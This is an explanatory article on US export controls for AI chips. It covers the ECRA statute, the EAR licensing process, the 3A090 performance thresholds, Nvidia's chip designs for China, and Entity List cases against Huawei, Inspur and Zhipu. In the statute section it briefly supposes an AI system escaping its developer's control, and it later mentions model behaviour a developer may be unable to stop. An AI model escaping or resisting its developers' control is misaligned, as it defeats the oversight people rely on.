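# US export controls on AI chips, the Entity List, and AI safety regulation

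## How US export controls work and what AI safety rules are

Export controls are laws that restrict which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave a country and who may receive them. The United States has long applied them to weapons and to "dual-use" items, civilian goods that also have military uses. In October 2022 it extended them to the most powerful chips for artificial intelligence (AI). Since then the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces the dual-use rules, has required a licence to send such chips to China and a changing set of other countries. BIS also keeps the Entity List, which names foreign companies and other organisations that may not receive controlled items without a licence.

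Export controls affect who can train a frontier model, an AI model at or near the highest capability of its time, because training one takes computing power ("compute") that only large numbers of advanced chips can supply. But the controls come from national security law and mostly do not regulate how developers train, test or release models. A control can therefore keep chips from a Chinese company without addressing whether any model is safe.

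### The statute and its purposes

BIS draws its main powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which Congress passed as part of that year's defence authorization law. The act is in Title 50 of the U.S. Code (*War and National Defense*). In its opening statement of policy, Congress allowed export controls to restrict items that "would make a significant contribution to the military potential" of another country, to the detriment of US security, and to further US foreign policy. More specific purposes include keeping items out of weapons programmes, terrorism and attacks on critical infrastructure, preserving US military superiority, and protecting human rights. The statement covers harms that somebody intends but does not mention unintended harms, such as an AI system escaping its developer's control.

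Under the same statement, the government may use controls only after fully considering their effect on the economy. It must also keep checking that they do not damage US technological leadership, which Congress tied to American companies' ability to compete in world markets. Congress also conceded that controls are generally less effective when one country imposes them alone on goods that buyers can easily get elsewhere. An administration can therefore cite this text either to stop chip sales to China or to permit them. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which opened the way for some sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, cited ECRA as its authority and US leadership in AI as its reason.

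BIS can also move quickly because ECRA exempts it from the usual duty to publish a proposed rule and hear objections first. The H200 rule took effect on the day it was published, 15 January 2026. The rule on remote access to chips also took effect on the day it was published, 19 November 2026, and the public could comment over the following 60 days.

### What the regulations cover

BIS exercises its powers through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). BIS's *Part 734*, which defines their scope, brings four main classes of item under them:

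- anything physically in the United States;
- US-origin items, wherever they are;
- foreign-made goods with more than a set share of controlled US content;
- certain goods that a foreign factory makes with US technology or equipment.

The third class depends on the de minimis rule. A foreign-made product generally escapes the EAR if controlled US content makes up no more than 25 per cent of its value, or 10 per cent if the product is going to one of a few countries under the strictest US restrictions, such as Iran. The 25 per cent threshold ordinarily applies to China. A German company that builds a $100,000 machine with $20,000 of controlled American parts can therefore generally send it to China without regard to the EAR, but the EAR would apply if those parts were worth $30,000. For some sensitive items BIS sets no minimum, so any controlled US content brings the product under the EAR.

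The fourth class matters more for AI chips. Under the foreign direct product rule, US controls extend to goods made abroad if they are the "direct product" of specified US technology or software, or if they come from a plant whose essential equipment is itself such a product. Chip factories everywhere rely on American design software and on American machines for making and testing chips. A chip that a Taiwanese factory makes for a customer in another country can therefore fall under US law without entering the United States. The rule's advanced computing version covers such chips, and the computers that contain them, whatever their destination.

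The EAR generally does not apply to software and technology that someone has published, for instance by posting it online for anyone to download, or to the results of fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish. Encryption software is a partial exception.

Being subject to the EAR does not by itself mean that anyone needs a licence. An American office chair in Lyon is subject to the EAR, and its owner can almost always do as he likes with it. The need for a licence arises when an item moves, or changes hands, in a way that another part of the regulations restricts. BIS distinguishes these movements:

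| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Export | Sending an item out of the United States | A Texas company ships servers to Malaysia |
| Reexport | Sending an item subject to the EAR from one foreign country to another | The Malaysian buyer ships them on to China |
| In-country transfer | A change of user or use within one foreign country | The buyer sells them to a neighbour in Kuala Lumpur |
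| Deemed export | Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States | A chip designer in California shows controlled production methods to a Chinese engineer |

A deemed export is treated as an export to the foreign national's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The concept applies to knowledge and source code, but not to finished hardware or object code, the machine-readable form of a program.

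### One shipment of AI servers

Suppose the Texas company has a $100 million order from a cloud company in Kuala Lumpur for servers built around H200 chips. It may need a licence because of what the item is, where it is going, or who will use it and for what. BIS's *Part 732*, a guide to the regulations for exporters, sets out the order in which to check these.

*What is it?* The seller looks up the servers on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Advanced AI chips fall under ECCN 3A090 if they exceed certain performance thresholds, and computers that contain them fall under 4A090 or a related entry. The seller can classify the servers itself or ask BIS for a ruling, which BIS aims to give within 14 days. If the seller gets the classification wrong and exports without a required licence, it is still liable.

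For most goods, the seller checks the destination on the Country Chart, a grid of countries against reasons for control, where an X in the relevant box means the export needs a licence. BIS separately lists the destinations for which AI chips need a licence. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, these are now three groups of countries that raise security, missile or arms-embargo concerns, plus Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS added in November 2026 because of the risk that buyers there would divert chips to China. The arms-embargo group, Country Group D:5, includes China, and the chip rules treat Macau the same way.

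So the Texas company needs a licence. The new requirement would not have applied if the Malaysian customer had belonged to an American parent company and the seller had reported the sale. If the parent were Chinese, the seller would need a licence even to send the servers to Germany, because BIS requires one for any buyer with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in a D:5 country or Macau.

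*Who will use it, and for what?* The seller checks the customer against the Entity List and other lists, and the planned use against a set of forbidden uses, including weapons of mass destruction and certain supercomputers in China. Unlike the first two checks, these prohibitions apply to everything subject to the EAR, including ordinary goods not listed on the Commerce Control List, so even an office chair may need a licence if the customer is on the Entity List.

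Before applying for a licence, the seller checks whether a licence exception applies. An exception is a standing permission to ship without an individual licence if the transaction meets stated conditions. Exceptions can remove a licence requirement based on the item and its destination, but generally not one based on who will use the item or for what purpose.

If no exception fits, the seller applies for a license. BIS's *Part 750* sets the timetable for each stage of the review, and the government must decide or send the case to the President within 90 days in total.

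| Stage | Days allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| BIS checks the application and refers it to other departments | 9 | 9 |
| The departments recommend approval or denial | 30 | 39 |
| If they disagree, the chair of an interagency Operating Committee decides | 14 | 53 |
| A dissenting department may appeal | 5 | 58 |
| The Advisory Committee on Export Policy votes | 11 | 69 |
| A dissenting department may appeal again | 5 | 74 |
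| The Export Administration Review Board votes | 11 | 85 |
| A dissenting department may appeal to the President | 5 | 90 |

Few cases need every step. Many take longer than the table shows, because BIS doesn't count the time it spends waiting for more information, checking the customer abroad or seeking assurances from a foreign government.

The Departments of Defense, State and Energy may review any application. Energy looks mainly at nuclear proliferation, while Defense and State are interested in items that BIS controls for "regional stability". The AI chip rules fall under that heading, so Defense and State matter most in a chip case. A department that doesn't respond within 30 days counts as having no objection. BIS itself weighs the item, the end use, the reliability of each party and any available intelligence. These factors don't include how the customer would test an AI model before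 releasing it, though BIS may consult other agencies.

Officials' decisions depend heavily on the review policy that BIS has set for the item and destination. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse the application unless there is a special reason to grant it. Under case-by-case review, they judge the application on its facts, without leaning towards refusal at the start. The H200 rule of January 2026 uses both policies. An American seller that meets a list of conditions gets case-by-case review for shipments from the United States to users in China, while a reseller who wants to send the same chips to China from a third country still faces a presumption of denial. BIS expected the rule to add about 100 applications a year, because companies are more likely to apply when they do not expect a refusal.

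If BIS intends to refuse a license, it must tell the applicant why, as far as national security permits, and what changes might lead it to reconsider. The applicant has 20 days to reply. Unless BIS changes its mind, the refusal becomes final on the 45th day, and the applicant then has 45 days to appeal.

A licence covers only the items, uses and parties in the application. If the seller obtained it with a false statement, it is void from the day it was issued, and BIS can revoke any licence without notice. ECRA, as Congress passed it in 2018, allows a fine of up to $1 million for each wilful violation and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. BIS can instead impose a civil penalty of up to $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For the Texas company's order, the maximum civil penalty would be $200 million. BIS can also issue a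 denial order, which bars a person or company from US export trade. Liability extends beyond the seller, because nobody may go ahead with a transaction knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur.

### Private letters and domestic buyers

BIS can require a single company to get a licence for a particular kind of transaction without publishing a rule, by sending it an "is informed" letter. The company must comply, and its competitors may not know the letter exists. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) describes the legal basis as a power to require licences for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Commerce has used this power fairly regularly against sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and a public rule has often followed. The regulations also allow BIS to give such notice orally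 for foreign-made goods, as long as a senior official confirms it in writing within two working days.

A buyer inside the United States normally needs no licence, because BIS does not count shipments between US states and territories as exports. A seller still may not ship to a domestic address knowing that the goods will go abroad illegally, and the deemed export rule still applies to technology and source code. Within those limits, an American developer can buy any number of AI chips without having to tell BIS what it plans to train.

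### Why chips became the point of control

A government that wants to slow another country's progress in AI could try to restrict data, research, skilled people or chips. Data and research are easy to copy, and much of the research is public and so outside the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Chips are easier to restrict because they are physical objects and a frontier developer needs thousands of them. Meta used more than 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to train the largest model in its Llama 3.1 family in 2024. A cluster of that size is also hard to improvise because it needs specialised networking and a lot of electricity.

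The supply is also concentrated. Nvidia designs the largest share of the world's AI chips. The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company makes most of the advanced chips designed outside China, and one Dutch company, ASML, sells the lithography machines that the most advanced factories depend on. Because this whole supply chain uses American tools, the foreign direct product rule gives Washington legal control over nearly all of it. This partly addresses ECRA's concern about controls that one country imposes alone, because for at least several years Chinese buyers had no equivalent chip to buy instead. The control is far from perfect, since people can smuggle chips or rent them remotely, and developers who are short of chips have a strong incentive to use them more efficiently.

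BIS itself justifies the controls on military grounds. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), it argues that a rival could use large amounts of computing power to train and run AI models that support its armed forces and intelligence services. Its examples are weapons development, cyber-espionage, the theft of algorithms and disinformation. (The document uses the term "super intelligence" for AI because of an executive order.) People who work on AI safety share some of these concerns, and fear that a model could help someone build a biological weapon. BIS responds by keeping computing power from particular countries, but it does not ask those who are allowed to have it to make their models less dangerous.

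### What AI safety regulation means

AI safety regulation takes up that second task by requiring developers of AI models to assess the dangers a model poses, report those dangers and any serious incidents, and reduce the dangers. These include deliberate misuse, such as in a cyberattack, and behaviour that the developer never intended and may be unable to stop. The requirements usually depend on the model, often on how much computation was used to train it, and they apply even to developers that sell only domestically. The European Union and California have passed such laws. The US federal government has relied on other tools, and Just Security warned in June 2026 that unless Washington considers broader safety rules, the Commerce Department may have nothing to use against a dangerous model except one-off private directives under export control law.

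## The chip thresholds of October 2022 and October 2023

In August 2022 the US government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell China the A100, then its standard chip for training AI models, or the newer and faster H100. On 7 October BIS released a rule that put the same restriction on every seller. It defined the controlled chips by performance rather than by name, so it also covered other companies' chips and chips that nobody had designed yet. A month later Nvidia had a new chip for China that fell just outside the definition, and in October 2023 BIS rewrote the definition.

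### The rule of October 2022

BIS gave military and human rights reasons for the rule. According to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), China was using advanced computing to make military decisions faster, to run autonomous systems for radar and jamming, and to improve its calculations for nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. China was also using AI to monitor and track its own citizens. BIS required a licence to export the chips to anyone in China, with a presumption of denial for most applications. It did not limit the requirement to military buyers because, it argued, China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which removes barriers between civilian and defence industries, makes it hard for a seller to tell where a product will end up. BIS's reasons, like ECRA's statement of policy, concerned only deliberate harms.

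The new entry on the Commerce Control List, ECCN 3A090, covered a chip only if it reached both of these thresholds:

- processing performance of 4,800 or more, which is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers;
- a transfer rate of 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more, added up in both directions over all the chip's connections to other chips except memory.

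The bit length is the number of binary digits a chip uses for each number. Shorter numbers are less precise, but a chip can process more of them in the same time, and AI models tolerate the loss. Multiplying speed by bit length puts both kinds of arithmetic on one scale. In its data sheet for the A100, Nvidia (2021) gives 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit decimal numbers (312 TFLOPS) and 624 trillion on 8-bit whole numbers. The score is the same either way:

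312 × 16 = 4,992

624 × 8 = 4,992

If a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, the highest score counts. At 64 bits, the usual length for simulating a nuclear explosion, the A100 reaches only 19.5 TFLOPS, which gives a score of 1,248. Weapons design was one of BIS's main reasons for the rule, but the rule covered the A100 because of its speed at the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses.

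Nvidia lists the H100's 16-bit speed as 1,979 TFLOPS, with an asterisk. According to an older Nvidia data sheet (2024), the asterisk means that the figure assumes "sparsity", a technique in which the chip skips some of the numbers that a developer has set to zero. Without sparsity, the speed is half as high. BIS counts only this lower speed, so the H100's score is about 989 × 16, or 15,800, more than three times the threshold.

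BIS included the transfer rate because the thousands of chips in a frontier training run have to exchange intermediate results throughout, and a chip with slow connections spends much of its time waiting. NVLink, Nvidia's system for linking its chips, carries 600 GB/s on the A100 and 900 GB/s on the H100. The A100 met the transfer threshold exactly and exceeded the processing threshold by 4 per cent, so BIS probably set both thresholds with that chip in mind.

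The chip controls took effect on 21 October 2022. The same rule restricted equipment for making advanced chips, so that China could not easily replace the imports with its own production.

### The A800 and H800

Because 3A090 covered only chips that reached both thresholds, Nvidia could keep selling to China by staying below one of them. In November 2022 it announced the A800, which had the A100's full processing performance of 4,992 but a connection speed of only 400 GB/s. BIS had tried to stop sellers from using a software limit that the buyer could remove, by covering any chip that was "programmable to have" a connection speed at or above the threshold. Nvidia said that nobody could reprogram the A800 to exceed the limit. In 2023 it modified the H100 in the same way to make the H800, which kept the H100's speed at AI arithmetic but had a connection speed of 400 GB/s instead of 900.

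Chinese buyers lost fairly little from the slower connections, which make no difference to work that fits on one chip. Slower connections do lengthen large training runs, but engineers can recover part of the lost time by dividing the model so that less data crosses between chips, and by sending data while the chips are calculating. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its best-known models on H800s. BIS had justified the rule by China's military use of AI, but for about a year the rule let Chinese companies buy chips with more than three times the threshold for processing performance.

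### The rule of October 2023

In its revised rule, BIS (2023) acknowledged that some chips outside the 2022 definition offered "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models. The new rule, which took effect on 17 November 2023, dropped the transfer rate from the definition. BIS told one commenter that it had kept the transfer rate, but the binding text of 3A090 contains no such test. Slowing a chip's connections no longer exempted it from the controls, and both the A800 and the H800 now needed a licence.

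The revised definition has two measures. The first is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion "multiply-accumulate" steps the chip can perform each second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, and AI models consist largely of such steps. The formula multiplies MacTOPS by 2 because manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is normally the figure on the data sheet. If a chip has several processing units, the seller adds up their scores. The A100's TPP is 4,992, the same as its score under the old rule.

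The new formula mainly removed ambiguity. Commenters had complained that "operations" had no agreed meaning. The 2022 rule had also left some doubt about bit length, which it defined as the highest of any input or output. AI chips often multiply 16-bit numbers but keep the running total in 32 bits, so a literal reading could have doubled the A100's score. Since 2023, only the bit length of the inputs to the multiplication has counted.

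The other measure, performance density, was new:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

The die is the piece of silicon that holds the chip's circuits. BIS added density because a buyer could otherwise get round a limit on TPP by buying more, smaller chips. If a company cut the A100's design into thirds, each small chip would have a TPP of 1,664, far below 4,800, and three together would match an A100. But each would have a third of the A100's 826 square millimetres, so its density would be the same, about 6.0. BIS set a density threshold of 5.92, just below that, for any chip with a TPP of at least 1,600. Only silicon with non-planar transistors, the type in all recent advanced chips, counts towards the area, so a designer can't lower the density by adding cheap silicon from an older process.

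The 2023 rule divides controlled chips into two classes, each with two alternative tests:

| Paragraph of 3A090 | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| a.1 | 4,800 or more | Any |
| a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| b.1 | 2,400 or more, but less than 4,800 | 1.6 or more, but less than 5.92 |
| b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, but less than 5.92 |

Paragraph a covers the most powerful chips, and paragraph b covers chips that a "sufficiently well-resourced actor" could still use to train large AI systems. A seller may ship a data-centre chip under paragraph b to China without an individual licence if it notifies BIS first and the government doesn't object within 25 days. This exception, called Notified Advanced Computing, excludes military buyers and uses. BIS expected about 3,000 notices a year.

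Chips for gaming and other consumer uses face looser controls. 3A090 does not apply to a chip with a TPP below 4,800, whatever its density, if the chip is neither designed nor marketed for data centres. Above that level, sellers can use the notification procedure, as with Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card with a TPP of about 5,300. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers a version with about a tenth of its processing cores disabled, which brought the TPP under 4,800.

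BIS also extended the 2022 chip licence requirement beyond China because it worried that buyers in other countries would pass chips on. The requirement now covered most countries in the three groups of concern, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, but not Malaysia or Singapore. For covered countries outside the arms-embargo group, D:5, BIS set a presumption of approval, so its main aim there was to see who was buying.

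Controls based on location alone missed Chinese companies that were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and running data centres abroad. The 2023 rule therefore required a licence for any buyer with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country, wherever the chips were going. The rule did not cover a Japanese company renting computing time in its own data centre to a Chinese company, because no chip is exported to a Chinese buyer. BIS asked for comments on this gap but did not close it.

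The foreign direct product rule can apply to a chip that a Taiwanese factory makes for a Chinese designer, but the factory may not know the chip's TPP. BIS therefore told factories to treat an order as a rough warning sign if the customer has its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country and the product has more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, a fast type of memory that sits next to the processor. A factory can estimate the number of transistors by multiplying the area of the die by the number its process fits into each square millimetre. If the result is above 50 billion, the factory has to find out more or risk breaking the law.

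### The design of the H20

Nvidia responded to the 2023 rule with another chip for China, the H20. It uses the same die as the H100, with an area of 814 square millimetres, but much of the processing capacity is switched off. By its published specifications it reaches 148 TFLOPS at 16 bits:

TPP = 148 × 16 = 2,368

Performance density = 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.9

This puts the H20 outside every paragraph of 3A090:

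- a.1 requires a TPP of 4,800, and the H20 has about half of that.
- a.2 requires a density of 5.92, and the H20 again has about half.
- b.1 requires a TPP of 2,400. The H20 misses it by 32, or 1.3 per cent. Its density of 2.9 is well above the 1.6 that b.1 also requires, so a slightly faster H20 would have come under the rule.
- b.2 requires a TPP of 1,600, which the H20 has, and a density of 3.2, which it misses by about 9 per cent.

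The H20 is close to the most powerful single-die data-centre chip that Nvidia could send to China without a licence or a notice. A chip with a TPP of 2,400 or more stays outside 3A090 only if its density is below 1.6, which requires a die area of more than 1,500 square millimetres. Current lithography machines can't print a single die much larger than 850, so a single-die chip has to stay below a TPP of 2,400, and the H20 has 98.7 per cent of that. At a TPP just under 2,400, a chip needs about 750 square millimetres to keep its density below 3.2, so Nvidia had to use a very large die and leave much of it idle. In this respect the density rule worked, because it made Nvidia use a much larger area of advanced silicon for each unit of performance for China.

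The table compares Nvidia's five chips. The last two columns show whether the chip needed a licence for China under each version of 3A090.

| Chip | TPP | Density | Connections to other chips (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2,039 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2,039 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,800 | 19 | 900 | 3,350 | Yes | Yes |
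| H800 | 15,800 | 19 | 400 | 3,350 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 | No | No |

Under the 2022 rule, Nvidia kept its chips' computing performance and slowed the connections between them. Under the 2023 rule, BIS no longer counted the transfer rate, so Nvidia gave the H20 only 15 per cent of the H100's computing performance but the same 900 GB/s transfer rate, along with faster memory. The government soon required a licence for the H20 as well, but it did so by letter, without changing these thresholds.

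### What TPP and density leave out

The most important omission from the thresholds is memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read data from its own memory. The 2022 rule expressly excluded connections to memory from the transfer rate, and neither TPP nor performance density includes them. This simplification is tolerable for training, which involves a lot of arithmetic for each piece of data the chip reads, but it makes the thresholds a poor guide to how well a chip runs a finished model.

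A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip has to read the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, and it performs only about two operations with each. A model with 70 billion 8-bit weights takes up 70 gigabytes. The H20 reads 4,000 gigabytes a second, so it needs 17.5 milliseconds to read the weights once. It performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it finishes the 140 billion operations for each token in about half a millisecond and spends the rest of the time waiting for memory. When it serves one user, it can produce at most 57 tokens a second. The H100 has more than six times the processing performance, but its limit is 48 because its memory is slower.

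This overstates the H20's value to a large company, which would serve many users at once. The chip can then read the weights once for all of them, but the arithmetic grows with each user. On the same figures, and ignoring the extra memory each conversation takes up, the H20's processor becomes the bottleneck at about 37 simultaneous users and the H100's at nearly 300. The H20 is also much slower at reading a long prompt, which requires a lot of arithmetic. Still, it is far closer to the H100 at generating text than their TPPs of 2,368 and 15,800 suggest. This matters for training too, because developers now train models partly by having them write many trial answers and rewarding the good ones.

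In December 2024 BIS restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory to China as a separate component, but it did not add memory bandwidth to the tests for finished processors such as the H20.

TPP and density are also measured per chip, and 3A090 sets no limit on how many uncontrolled chips a customer may buy. On paper, 6.7 H20s have the processing performance of one H100, so matching the 16,000 H100s that Meta used for its largest Llama 3.1 model would take about 107,000 H20s. The cost of buying that many chips, powering them and keeping them working together is a real obstacle, but a rich enough company could do it without breaking any rule.

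### The case for a bright line

The main reason to publish an exact threshold, even though the largest chip designer will build right up to it, is that everyone else has to apply it. A seller can work out a chip's TPP from a data sheet in a minute without knowing the customer's plans, which BIS thinks are hard to discover in China anyway. In the 43 public comments on the 2022 rule, some commenters complained that it was already too complicated. One warned that smaller companies would either break it without noticing or stop legal sales to be safe. BIS considered writing a practical guide to the calculation, but decided with its technical advisers that a simpler formula would be better.

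A vaguer standard, such as "chips useful for training advanced AI", would be harder to design around. It would also give officials wide discretion over a very large market and leave companies unsure which products they may sell. Those companies would probably give up some sales that pose no danger, and ECRA requires BIS to consider the effect of its controls on the US economy.

The objection to a published threshold is that chipmakers can design products to stay within it. When one commenter suggested that companies' compliance programmes made further controls unnecessary, BIS replied that such programmes "are designed to follow the rules as they are written". Nvidia twice designed chips to do this, legally. BIS had refused to delay the 2022 rule by six months because Chinese buyers could have used the time to stockpile equipment and parts, yet Nvidia's A800 remained legal for about a year.

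On balance, the record favours a bright line that BIS revises quickly. The 2022 line caused trouble more because of what it measured than because of its precision, since a chip could have unlimited processing performance as long as its connections were slow. The 2023 rule closed that route, and the H20 is a much weaker training chip than the H800. A fixed line also becomes stricter relative to the frontier as chips improve. Nvidia's B200, announced in 2024, has a TPP of about 36,000, roughly 15 times that of the H20. However, the line does not limit the chips that China designs and makes for itself, and BIS conceded that its controls might create an opportunity for Chinese suppliers.

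In the 2023 rule, BIS also asked for technical proposals that would exempt a product from 3A090 if its hardware prevented large training runs, but the rule itself contained no such exemption. BIS's example was a group of up to 256 AI chips that could exchange data freely among themselves but could send or receive no more than 1 GB/s outside the group. The chips would identify one another by cryptographic signatures, with the keys held in tamper-proof hardware. A customer could then train small and medium-sized models but could not join thousands of groups together to train a frontier model. This approach came closer to regulating AI development than the TPP and density thresholds did, because it limited the size of the training run. BIS's concern was still military, though. It wanted to keep China from training "large dual-use AI foundation models with capabilities of concern", and the proposal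 included no test of what a model could do.

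## The Entity List: Huawei, Inspur and Zhipu

The thresholds in 3A090 determine which chips are controlled, while the Entity List names buyers and restricts sending them almost anything subject to the EAR. The list includes the chip designer Huawei, the server maker Inspur and the AI developer Zhipu. BIS's published reasons for listing them concern China's armed forces and sanctions on Iran, and do not mention the safety of AI models.

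### How a company gets on and off the list

BIS created the list in 1997 to keep goods out of foreign weapons programmes. BIS (2008) later widened the grounds for listing and set out a right to request removal. The current text, BIS's *License requirements that apply to entities acting or at significant risk*, requires the US government to have reasonable cause to believe, "based on specific and articulable facts", that a company has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. Examples include supporting terrorism, supplying conventional weapons and obstructing a BIS check on how a buyer is using American goods. Protecting human rights counts as a foreign policy interest. The US government doesn't have to prove a violation, and a company can be listed because its own government keeps refusing to allow inspections. BIS may not use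 this power to list a US person.

The End-User Review Committee decides which companies to add to or remove from the Entity List and when to change their entries. The Department of Commerce chairs the committee, and the other members are the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, and sometimes the Treasury. Under BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, any member department can propose a company, and the committee votes within 30 days unless all members agree to wait. Adding a company takes a majority vote, but removing one or changing its entry takes a unanimous vote, so a single department can block a removal. A department that loses a vote can appeal to the interagency bodies that settle licence disputes, and finally to the President. The interagency bodies decide by majority, so they may overrule a department that blocked a removal.

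The company gets no hearing before the vote. Afterwards it can ask to be removed, and BIS may agree if the company has stopped the conduct and is unlikely to resume it. If the committee refuses, the company has no further appeal within the department, and ECRA exempts BIS from the statute that companies usually use to challenge an agency in court. Diplomatic interests can also influence removals. In January 2025 the committee removed three Indian nuclear organisations, and BIS explained in the Federal Register (2025), the US government's journal of rules, that this would reduce barriers to energy cooperation with India.

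Entity List restrictions apply whenever a listed company is a party to the transaction, for instance as buyer, recipient or end user. License applications to supply Huawei or Zhipu face a presumption of denial. The list restricts only what people send to a listed company, so Americans may still buy its products and download its published models.

A listing changes little for the most powerful chips. Sellers already need a licence to supply them to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, as BIS (2026) reminded exporters in guidance dated 31 May. A listing mainly extends the licence requirement to goods below the thresholds, such as ordinary processors, networking equipment and software.

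It also covers only items subject to the EAR, and many goods that a foreign factory makes for a foreign customer are not. For selected companies, BIS closes this gap with a footnote to the entry, which applies a special version of the foreign direct product rule. Three footnotes matter for AI chips:

| Footnote | Introduced | Companies | Foreign-made goods it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2020 | Huawei and its affiliates | Chips and other electronics made with specified US technology or equipment |
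| 4 | October 2022 | Supercomputer builders and AI chip designers | Chips and computers made with specified US technology or equipment |
| 5 | December 2024 | Companies that support China's production of advanced chips | Chipmaking equipment |

### Huawei

Huawei, a Shenzhen maker of telecoms equipment and phones, also designs AI chips through its subsidiary HiSilicon. BIS listed it on 16 May 2019 with 68 affiliates, including HiSilicon, in 26 countries and territories. The main reason, according to BIS's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019), was a 13-count indictment in New York accusing Huawei of supplying American goods, technology and banking services to Iran without permission, and of obstructing the authorities. No court had tried the case, but a listing requires only reasonable cause, not a conviction. BIS included the affiliates because it expected Huawei to use them to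 get round the restrictions. It added 46 more that August.

The listing stopped American companies from shipping to Huawei without a licence, but Huawei's best chips came from Taiwan. HiSilicon designed these chips, including the Ascend 910 AI processor, and the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) made them. Such a chip was generally outside the EAR if it contained little controlled US content.

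BIS created footnote 1 in May 2020 to control these chips. In the Federal Register (2020), it gave the example of a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. If equipment essential to making the chip derives from specified US technology, and the design comes from a footnote 1 company, the finished chip is subject to the EAR. The foundry then needs a licence if it knows that the chip is going to a footnote 1 company. Until 14 September, foundries could still deliver chips that were in production before 15 May.

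Huawei could still buy chips that other companies had designed. BIS restricted those purchases in August 2020 by extending the control to most foreign-made chips produced with US technology, whoever designed them, if Huawei was a party to the deal. The same rule added more Huawei affiliates to the Entity List and replaced a temporary general licence with a narrower one, according to the government summary in Visual Compliance's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List*.

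Huawei turned to SMIC, China's largest foundry, which was years behind TSMC and could not buy the most advanced lithography machines. The Huawei listing has probably limited China's supply of AI chips more than any other listing, although BIS did not mention AI when it gave its reasons in 2019. BIS was partly concerned about telecoms, and it still reviews license applications for some foreign-made items case by case if the items support only networks and devices below the 5G standard.

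### Inspur

Inspur builds the servers that hold AI chips. When BIS listed its parent company, Inspur Group, on 2 March 2023, it was the largest server maker in China and the third largest in the world, according to DatacenterDynamics' *US government blacklists China's largest server maker Inspur*. BIS (2023) said it listed 18 Chinese companies for acquiring or trying to acquire US-origin items in support of China's military modernisation. Caixin's *U.S. Expands Crackdown on China With Export Ban on Inspur, BGI* (2023) named Inspur among the companies listed for this reason.

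The entry named Inspur Group but not its subsidiaries, and BIS treated unlisted subsidiaries as separate companies. A seller could therefore keep supplying a subsidiary, provided it took care that the goods did not end up with the parent. Within a week, a Commerce spokesperson said the department was reviewing the entry, according to Al Jazeera's *US tech firms grapple with latest curbs on China's Inspur*.

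BIS did not list the main server business, Inspur Electronic Information Industry, until March 2025, when it added six Inspur subsidiaries, five in China and one in Taiwan. BIS gave more specific reasons than before in the Federal Register (2025), accusing the subsidiaries of helping Inspur develop supercomputers for military use, particularly by acquiring or trying to acquire American parts. Those reasons concern who would use the computers, so they would apply equally to a machine that simulated explosions and never ran an AI model.

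### Zhipu

Zhipu, a Beijing company also known as Z.ai, develops the GLM family of large language models. BIS listed it and related companies, ten in all, on 16 January 2025. This is the only one of the three listings that directly concerns AI development. BIS stated in the Federal Register that the companies advance China's military modernisation "through the development and integration of advanced artificial intelligence research". It named no military customer, project or model.

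Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis and would not significantly affect its business. It added that it had always promoted AI development to the highest safety standards, according to Yicai Global's *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big Business Impact*. At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, Zhipu had signed voluntary commitments to publish how it would assess and manage severe risks from its models. BIS did not discuss whether Zhipu had kept them. Based on the published reasoning, Zhipu could improve its case for removal by giving up military work, but not by testing its models more thoroughly.

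Zhipu has kept releasing large models. GLM-4.5, released in July 2025, has 355 billion weights, of which it uses 32 billion for each token. Zhipu released GLM-4.6 in September 2025 and GLM-5, which has 744 billion weights, in February 2026. It published the weights of all three for anyone to download, including people in the United States. Zhipu sold shares on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

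Zhipu has disclosed more about the chips that run its models than about the chips that trained them. Its chief executive said that GLM-4.5 could run on eight of Nvidia's H20s, and Zhipu adapted GLM-4.6 to chips from two Chinese designers, Cambricon and Moore Threads. Training a model without American chips is harder than running one. Zhipu's clearest example is GLM-Image, an image generator that it released in January 2026 and says it trained entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips. With about 16 billion weights, GLM-Image is much smaller than the main GLM models, so it doesn't show that Zhipu could train a frontier language model on Ascend chips.

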